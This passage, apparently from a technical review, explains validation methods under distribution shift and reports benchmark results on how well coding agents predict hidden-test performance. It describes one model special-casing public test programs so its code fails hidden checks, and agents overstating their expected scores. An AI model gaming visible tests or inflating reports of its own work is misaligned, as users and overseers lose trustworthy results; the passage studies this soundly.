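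The two results are compatible because Ploton and colleagues' measurements came in dense clusters with large gaps between them. Random folds test how well a model predicts near its measurements, and spatial folds test how well it predicts far from them. The accuracy of the whole map depends on how much of it lies near a measurement.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, recommend choosing folds to match these distances. Let F(d) be the share of map locations within distance d of a training point, and G(d) the share of training points within distance d of another training point. The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions,

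W = ∫ |F(d) − G(d)| dd.

Random folds are suitable when W is small. When it is large, the held-out points need to be further from the remaining training points, so that validation distances resemble those on the map. Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with four sampling patterns. The matched folds estimated the error reliably in three of them, but for prediction in an entirely new region, both matched and spatial folds underestimated it. The researchers therefore advise using a validation score only for places whose inputs are about as similar to the training data as the validation inputs were.

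These experiments test whether the estimated error is accurate, but not whether matched folds lead to a better choice between models. Matching should help that choice most when one model relies on nearby examples much more than another does.

### Adversarial validation

If the test inputs are available, an engineer can use adversarial validation to check whether they differ from the training inputs. The engineer labels each training row 0 and each test row 1, ignores the original labels, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Each row's prediction should come from a classifier that did not train on that row, since a flexible classifier could otherwise memorise which set it came from.

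The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that the classifier rates a random test row as more test-like than a random training row. A value near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference between the two sets, and a value near 1 means it can separate them almost perfectly. In the earlier two-group example, where the validation data are 90% group A and the test data are half A and half B, the highest value a classifier can reach is 0.70.

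Adversarial validation is more useful for finding which columns differ and checking whether a proposed validation set resembles the test set than for measuring how much the shift matters. A row number or date can push the classifier's score to 1 even if the model being evaluated never uses that column. If only the relationship between inputs and labels changes, the score stays at 0.5 because the classifier never sees the labels.

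Some engineers validate on the training rows that look most like test rows, but this can overcorrect. With 1,000 labelled rows in the two-group example, the 100 most test-like rows would all come from group B. On those rows, model 1 would score 60% and model 2 would score 80%, compared with true test scores of 77.5% and 86.0%. The ranking is correct here, but the validation scores would be the same even if model 2 were much worse on group A.

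### Importance-weighted validation

Weighting keeps all the validation cases and counts each one according to how common such cases are in the test data. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that this makes cross-validation unbiased under covariate shift. For a single validation set of n cases, the estimated loss is

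(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on case i and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the same ratio of test to validation density as before. In k-fold cross-validation, the same weights apply to the held-out cases in each fold.

The classifier from adversarial validation can supply the weights. If c(x) is its estimated probability that a row with input x is a test row, and it was trained on n_V validation rows and n_T test rows, Bayes' rule gives

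c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = n_T q(x) / (n_V p(x)),

and therefore

w(x) = (n_V/n_T) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

With 1,000 rows of each kind in the two-group example, this gives the familiar weights of 500/900 ≈ 0.556 for group A and 500/100 = 5 for group B. Model 1 is right on 855 validation cases from group A and 60 from group B, and model 2 on 828 and 80. Their weighted scores are

model 1: (0.556 × 855 + 5 × 60)/1,000 = 77.5%,

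model 2: (0.556 × 828 + 5 × 80)/1,000 = 86.0%.

These are the true test scores, and model 2 is now ahead.

*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* argues that using a sufficiently complex model does not remove the need for weighting. An overly complex model has too much variance, so someone still has to choose the right complexity, usually by cross-validation, which is itself biased under covariate shift.

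### What weighting costs

Weighted scores are noisier, because a few cases count for a lot. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each case's loss has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², which equals σ²/n_eff. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 ≈ 2,778, so

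n_eff = 1,000²/2,778 = 360.

The 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 360 cases drawn from the test distribution, which is still enough to choose correctly between these two models. Under the same assumptions as before, model 2 gets the higher weighted score on more than 99% of validation sets, but the higher unweighted score on only about 30%.

If the shift does not change the candidates' ranking, weighting only adds noise. In the earlier example of 50 candidates whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, selection with 1,000 cases recovered 66% of the possible gain, but it recovers only 47% when weighting reduces the effective sample to 360. An agent that weights its scores by default could choose worse programs on tasks where the unweighted ranking was right.

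Weighting can reduce the effective sample size much more in practice. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) estimated the error of nitrogen dioxide maps of Germany using 503 monitoring stations. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. Weighting the stations to represent the whole country lowered the estimated error by 15 to 35% compared with most other methods, so ordinary validation had probably overestimated the error. But the weighting also reduced the effective sample size to only 63.

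Nobody knows the true error of these maps, so the stronger evidence comes from simulations in the same paper. Brenning and Suesse compared several validation methods on random, clustered and environmentally biased samples, and only two stayed nearly unbiased on all three. Both removed training points near each validation point, to create a range of distances, and then weighted the results to match the distances and environmental conditions on the map. One took its weights from a classifier, while the other divided each variable into ranges and chose weights so that each range counted for its share of the map. Matching more variables in finer ranges reduced the effective sample to 13–19% of the validation cases when the samples were clustered or biased.

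### Test cases with no counterpart

Weighting becomes less reliable as some kinds of test case become rarer in the validation data, and it fails when they are missing. In the two-group example, if group B made up 1% of 1,000 validation cases, those ten cases would carry half the total weight, and the effective size would be about 40. If group B were missing entirely, rescaling the weights to average 1 would give model 1 a score of 95% and model 2 a score of 92%, so the wrong model would still be ahead.

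The average weight can reveal test cases that the validation data don't cover. In that last case, every validation row belongs to group A and has a weight of 0.5. Correct weights average 1 when the validation data cover every kind of test case, so an average of 0.5 means that half of the test data have no counterpart in the validation set. Rescaling the weights hides this. The adversarial classifier would also identify the group B rows as almost certainly test rows, which shows where new labels are most needed.

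### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods estimate test accuracy from the model's own predictions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method based on a confidence threshold. Let s(x) be a measure of the model's confidence on input x, such as the probability it gives to its preferred class. The method chooses a threshold t so that

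share of validation cases with s(x) < t = validation error,

and then estimates

test error = share of test cases with s(x) < t.

If a model is right on 90% of validation cases, and 90% of all validation cases have a confidence of at least 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 78% of test cases reach it, the estimated test accuracy is 78%. The share of cases that reach the threshold must match the model's accuracy both before and after the shift, but the individual confidence values don't have to be accurate probabilities.

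This often works well. With a common type of image network, the average error of the estimate was 0.8 points for natural shifts from ImageNet and 2.7 points for satellite images. It was 6.6 to 18.3 points on four datasets where the test images showed new subtypes of familiar classes, comparable to dog breeds absent from training. An error that large could easily reverse the ranking of two good programs.

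### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the share of cases on which two models make the same prediction. Computing this agreement requires no labels. Miller and colleagues had shown that accuracies before and after a shift often lie close to a straight line once both are on a probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(validation accuracy) + b.

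Baek and colleagues found that when this is true of neural networks, the agreement between pairs of networks lies close to nearly the same line. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either:

| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to its rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
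| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

An engineer can therefore plot agreement on the test inputs against agreement on the validation inputs. If the points lie close to a rising line, the validation ranking probably holds on the test data. The line can also be used to estimate test accuracy from validation accuracy. For the satellite images, a validation accuracy of 60% gives a predicted test accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 53.1% from the line fitted to actual accuracies.

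This simple conversion can't improve the choice of model, because a rising line leaves the models in the same order. A more detailed version can change the order because it also uses each model's agreement with the others on the test inputs. Its average error was at most 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts with a strong linear trend, 3.9 points on the eighth, and about 5 points on the wildlife and tissue images.

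Search agents often save predictions for the test cases already, so checking agreement would take little extra work. But the two lines match only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues found different slopes or intercepts for random forests and other older methods, and many agent-written programs for tabular data use models based on decision trees. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models and identifies SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, as another case where accuracy doesn't follow a line.

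### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, no method can estimate test accuracy correctly in every case, because the same unlabelled inputs can come from different shifts.

For example, suppose half of the leaves in the validation data have spots. Of the spotted leaves, 90% are diseased, and of the unspotted leaves, 30% are. In the test data, 62.5% of leaves have spots. Under covariate shift, spotted and unspotted leaves are as likely to be diseased as before, so 67.5% of test leaves are diseased. Under label shift, the disease itself has spread, while diseased and healthy leaves each look the same as before. This requires 80% of test leaves to be diseased. Two simple programs would have the following accuracies:

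| Program | Validation | Test under covariate shift | Test under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a leaf diseased if it has spots | 80% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Calls every leaf diseased | 60% | 67.5% | 80% |

The validation data, the test inputs and the programs' predictions are the same under both shifts, so any method that doesn't use test labels must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one. Here, which program is better also depends on which shift occurred, so the programs can't be ranked without test labels either. Choosing a method means making an assumption about the shift, which has to be based on knowledge of how the data arose.

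### What a few labelled test cases buy

Labeling a few test examples is enough to check such an assumption. Among 50 unspotted leaves from the test data, about 15 would be diseased under covariate shift and about 27 under label shift, a large enough difference to distinguish the two fairly reliably.

Labelled test cases also allow a direct estimate of accuracy. Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every location on the map has a known chance of selection. In their simulation, this gave unbiased estimates for all three sampling patterns, without any assumption about the shift. The selection has to be random, because labelling only the cases that are easy to reach or judge introduces a new shift.

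In the two-group example, model 2 would score higher on about 94% of random samples of 100 test cases, although each model's measured accuracy would still have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

If the goal is only to rank two models, labels are most useful on cases where their predictions differ, because the other cases don't affect which model scores higher. For a task with two classes, the models in the example would disagree on about 28% of test cases. Labelling 100 random cases from that 28% would put model 2 ahead more than 99% of the time, although it wouldn't show how accurate either model is.

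A set of 100 labelled test cases is too small to guide a whole search. If 50 programs had an average accuracy of 85% with a spread of one percentage point, choosing the one that scored highest on 100 random test cases would recover only about 27% of the possible gain. It makes more sense to narrow down the programs with the original validation data and save the labelled test cases for comparing a few finalists, especially those that a shift is likely to affect differently.

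## Whether agents can tell how their solutions will do on unseen cases

Current agents can partly tell which of their solutions will do best on unseen cases, but they greatly overestimate how well those solutions will do. Most of the evidence comes from *OWE-Bench*, the engineering benchmark released in November 2026. Solutions scored about 18 points higher on the cases the agents could test against than on hidden ones, and the agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average.

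### Provided and hidden cases

Researchers at the company Mercor collected 26 tasks written by experts: eight in software, seven in scientific computing, six in machine learning and five in physical engineering. An agent might have to speed up a database, design an electric aircraft or train a language model to solve chess puzzles. Time limits ranged from 4 to 18 hours. Each of 14 models attempted every task eight times, for 2,912 attempts in all.

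The agent gets some cases to work with, and the grader scores its final solution on others that it never sees. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers also used the same formula to score every final solution on the provided cases. This score, called the development score, serves as the validation score here. The match isn't exact, because some provided cases come with their answers and an agent can build its solution around them. On the aircraft task, the agent also cannot compute the development score itself. Only five of the 21 tasks are in machine learning.

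Scores are normalised so that different tasks can be averaged:

score = 100 × (r − b)/(c − b),

where r is the solution's raw score, b the score of a simple starting point and c an estimate of the best attainable score. Results below 0 or above 100 count as 0 or 100. A point therefore means different things on different tasks. A score of 100 requires solving every puzzle on the chess task, but on the concrete-building task it requires designs 0.37% cheaper than the best known ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6.

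### How much lower the hidden scores were

Development scores were 17.6 points higher than hidden scores on average. Two of the tasks are designed to test transfer to new conditions, and they had much larger gaps. The gap was 66.9 points for detecting faulty bearings on unfamiliar machines and 69.9 points for filling in areas covered by clouds in satellite images of new regions. Without these two tasks, the average gap falls to 12.3 points.

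| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap (points) | Share of the gap that models forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the hidden ones | 9 | 10.6 | about a fifth |
| Come with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 55% |
| Differ from the hidden ones by design | 8 | 23.8 | 27% |

Without the two transfer tasks, the average in the last row is only 9.0, so these few tasks don't show that a planned shift usually produces a larger gap.

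The gap in the first row needs another explanation, because its provided and hidden cases come from the same source. Two software tasks account for most of it, one on shortening a database script (54.3 points) and one on speeding up MicroPython, a small version of Python (25.1 points). The other seven tasks average 2.2 points. Software solutions must pass correctness checks before their speed or size counts, and 134 of 896 software attempts passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. Suppose an agent has fixed every failure that appeared in 50 provided workloads, but its program still fails on 2% of all possible workloads. If a single failure brings the score to zero, the program has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of scoring zero on 50 new workloads.

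The average gap on the five machine-learning tasks was 15.2 points, nearly all of it from the bearing task. The gaps on the other four ranged from 0.0 to 7.3 points and averaged 2.3, which fits the Kaggle results, where public and private scores were usually close.

The reported 95% interval for the overall gap is 16.0 to 19.3 points, which is too narrow to reflect the variation between tasks. Treating the 21 tasks as a sample of engineering work would widen it to roughly 8 to 27 points. The median task had a gap of 10.3 points.

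The tasks aren't a random sample. The researchers kept 26 of roughly 400 that had passed automated checks, and they rejected any task on which a leading agent's average score got two thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling. This favours tasks with large gaps, because a task is rejected as too easy if agents do well on both the provided and hidden cases, but can stay if they do well only on the provided ones. The average gap in ordinary engineering work is probably smaller.

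### Choosing among eight attempts

Development scores were more useful for ranking solutions. When one attempt was picked for each model and task, picking at random averaged 25.8 points on the hidden cases, picking the best development score averaged 32.2, and the oracle averaged 38.0. Picking by development score therefore gained 6.4 points over picking at random, or 52% of the oracle's gain. Under the earlier normal model, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

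Some of the oracle's advantage was luck. When the researchers graded the concrete-building designs on 16 new buildings, the attempts with the best development scores beat the oracle's original choices by 3 points.

The share recovered was usually smaller on tasks with larger gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across the 21 tasks. Nine of them show the pattern:

| Task | Gap (points) | Share of the oracle's gain recovered |
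|---|---|---|
| Training a model on chess puzzles | 0.1 | 99% |
| Extending how much text a model can handle | 7.3 | 77% |
| Designing an aircraft | 13.2 | 83% |
| Rebuilding free-form parts from drawings | 19.2 | 66% |
| Speeding up MicroPython | 25.1 | 19% |
| Rearranging a program's functions so it starts faster | 34.9 | 33% |
| Shortening a database script | 54.3 | 7% |
| Detecting bearing faults on new machines | 66.9 | 0% |
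| Filling cloud gaps in new regions | 69.9 | 9% |

If the gap were the same for every attempt, it wouldn't affect which one was chosen, so the large gaps must have varied between attempts or obscured differences between them. On the software tasks, some attempts failed the hidden checks and others passed. Those failures raise the average gap and also change how the attempts rank.

On the bearing task, any accuracy of 0.375 or higher earns a perfect score, and guessing gets 0.125. The best known method gets only 0.36 on unfamiliar machines, but every attempt by every model reached 0.375 on the provided data. Because all attempts had the same development score, choosing by that score was the same as choosing at random and recovered 0% of the oracle's gain. An uncapped score might have separated the attempts, so this result partly reflects how the task is scored. Without the bearing task, development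 scores recovered about 92% of the oracle's gain in machine learning.

A score can also stop being informative as it nears its maximum during a single search. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA. In the worst case, the agent kept raising its score on the 15 datasets it could test against, while its programs' scores on a held-out benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

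### The exception of Gemini 4 Argon

The 14 models rank in nearly the same order by development score as by hidden score (rank correlation 0.96). The main exception is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranks fifth by development score and eighth by hidden score. The gap between its two scores is 35.1 points, compared with 10.0 to 21.9 for the other models.

Argon's rise comes mostly from three tasks that involve rebuilding mechanical parts as computer-aided designs, where the provided parts come with their answers. On two of these tasks, it ranked first on the provided parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. In one attempt, it rebuilt two provided parts perfectly, then scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on hidden parts of the same kinds. Across the three tasks, its attempt with the best development score did no better on hidden parts than a randomly chosen attempt.

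This looks like validation overfitting, and Argon's behaviour on other tasks supports that reading. In seven of its eight MicroPython attempts, it wrote special fast code for functions in the public test programs, and all seven failed the hidden checks. The researchers speculate that some models learn this habit from training that rewards passing visible tests, but they haven't tested the idea.

### What the models forecast

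After each run, the researchers gave the same model the task instructions and the run's log, and asked it to forecast the development and hidden scores. They told it that the two sets of cases might differ. All 14 models still overestimated their hidden scores, by 13 to 40 points. Their 80% intervals contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs, and the score fell below the interval in 44%.

The models forecast an average gap of 5.5 points. Since the hidden score is the development score minus the gap, the error splits into two parts:

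error in hidden score = error in development score + (actual gap − forecast gap).

Agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. About 12 of those points came from underestimating the gap between the development and hidden scores, which they predicted would be 5.5 points but was 17.6. The other 9 or so must have come from overestimating the development score. Knowing the development score didn't help much, since agents that knew it still overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points.

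A forecast made from a log may differ from what the agent would have predicted when it submitted. But 89% of runs also contained an estimate, either a stated expectation or the agent's latest test result, and these were too high by 25 points.

Agents can also be too optimistic about their scores on cases they have already seen. Before each experiment, Smith had agents predict a range for their next score on the same 15 datasets. In the five versions of the system that included this step, the score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time. When it fell outside, the agent had usually been too optimistic, and the predictions didn't improve during a run. This evidence comes from one language model, GLM-4.7, on one task.

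*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence in software repair. Three models reviewed proposed fixes for 100 problems and predicted success rates of 61% to 77%, but the actual rates were 22% to 35%. The models were also barely better than chance at telling successful fixes from failed ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found every model overconfident, although most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance.

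The forecasts in *OWE-Bench* were more useful for ranking attempts than the reviewers' judgments in the software-repair study. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast recovered 41% of the oracle's gain, compared with 50% for the development score on the same attempts. One likely reason the forecasts were more useful than the reviews is that the forecasting models could read test results in the log, whereas the reviewers could read the code but not run it.

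Subtracting 21 points from every forecast would remove the average error but still leave large errors on individual tasks, because the gap ranged from −2.6 to 69.9 points and the models didn't predict where it would be largest. They forecast gaps of only 15 to 18 points on the two transfer tasks.

### Telling agents to validate more

To test whether more checking would help, the researchers gave finished solutions to new runs of the model that had written them. They used 192 solutions by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, from the concrete-building task and the task on rearranging a program's functions. Each solution got one extra hour with a neutral instruction and another with an instruction to validate. The validation instruction was to compare every change with the current solution on the provided cases, and to resubmit the original if no change was better.

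| | Neutral instruction | Instruction to validate |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted the solution unchanged | 2.6% | 17.7% |
| Improved it | 54% | 35% |
| Made it worse | 25% | 23% |

The instruction made agents more cautious, but it prevented more improvements than failures. The average hidden score differed by only −0.1 points (95% interval −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 runs that made a solution worse, the development score had held steady or risen, so comparing scores on the provided cases would not have revealed the decline.

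The test covers only two tasks, and on the second, Sol's starting solutions already had the maximum development score, so that score could not show further improvement. Still, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 500 software problems. When four models were prompted to write more or fewer test files than usual, many agents changed their behaviour, but the number of problems solved changed by at most 13, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

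### Whether agents test the wrong cases

The researchers attribute this to agents' checks too closely resembling the cases they already have. They examined failed attempts on the seven tasks where development scores were the worst guide for choosing solutions. In five of those tasks, the main failure was that the agent hadn't tested on cases like the hidden ones. For example, Opus never tried its data-storage program on a first batch of a million rows, and Sol judged its version of MicroPython only on the practice programs.

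Programming agents can also produce code that passes the tests they see but fails hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests that check a program's features one at a time, then ran hidden tests that combine those features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, especially in bigger programs, and longer searches did not remove the gap. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a model revised 220 software fixes that had failed automatically generated tests. After revision, 22 passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 still failed the hidden ones.

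The satellite task doesn't fit this pattern, because Opus did test its neural network on a new region. It kept the network even though the network did worse there, so the problem was how Opus used the result. Each of these failure analyses covers only one model's eight attempts, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

On the part-rebuilding tasks, Sol's programs compare each part they build, including hidden parts, with the input drawing or scan. In an experiment, disabling this comparison lowered development scores by 47 points and hidden scores by 26. The comparison therefore widened the gap even though it improved both scores, so a small gap is not a good goal in itself.

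Missing tests may explain why solutions fail, but not why the forecasts are so high, because a model that had tested only familiar cases could lower its forecast to account for that. The model named a risk that its solution would not generalise in about half of the runs, yet the forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as in the rest.

A more direct test of the explanation would ask some agents to build cases unlike the provided ones. The validation experiment asked only for more checks on the same cases. The closest evidence comes from Kaddour and colleagues, who told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. Overconfidence fell in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so it was no better at telling them apart. The other two lowered their estimates more for bad fixes, but the differences were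 not statistically significant.

### One long run or two shorter ones

Development scores are fairly good for choosing between attempts, so a user might split the available time into several attempts and keep the best. An experiment with Opus and Sol on five tasks compared one run at the full time limit with two runs at half the limit, submitting the one with the better development score. Each model repeated both arrangements 48 times per task.

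The single full-length run scored 5.7 points higher (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2) than the half-length run chosen from a pair by development score. A random half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length one, and choosing by development score recovered only 4.0 of those points. The choice was correct in 69% of pairs, close to the 72.2% that Zheng and colleagues found for agent-written programs. Even an oracle that always chose the better half-length run scored 3.4 points below the full-length run. The full-length run's advantage was largest on training a language model, at about 13 points, while two tasks were practically tied.

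Part of the loss came from telling the agent it had less time. On the aircraft task, Opus scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. The eight-hour runs took about 2.5 hours on average, so three would typically fit into eight hours. Choosing among three such runs could combine the benefits of a longer stated limit and several attempts, but the experiment did not test this.
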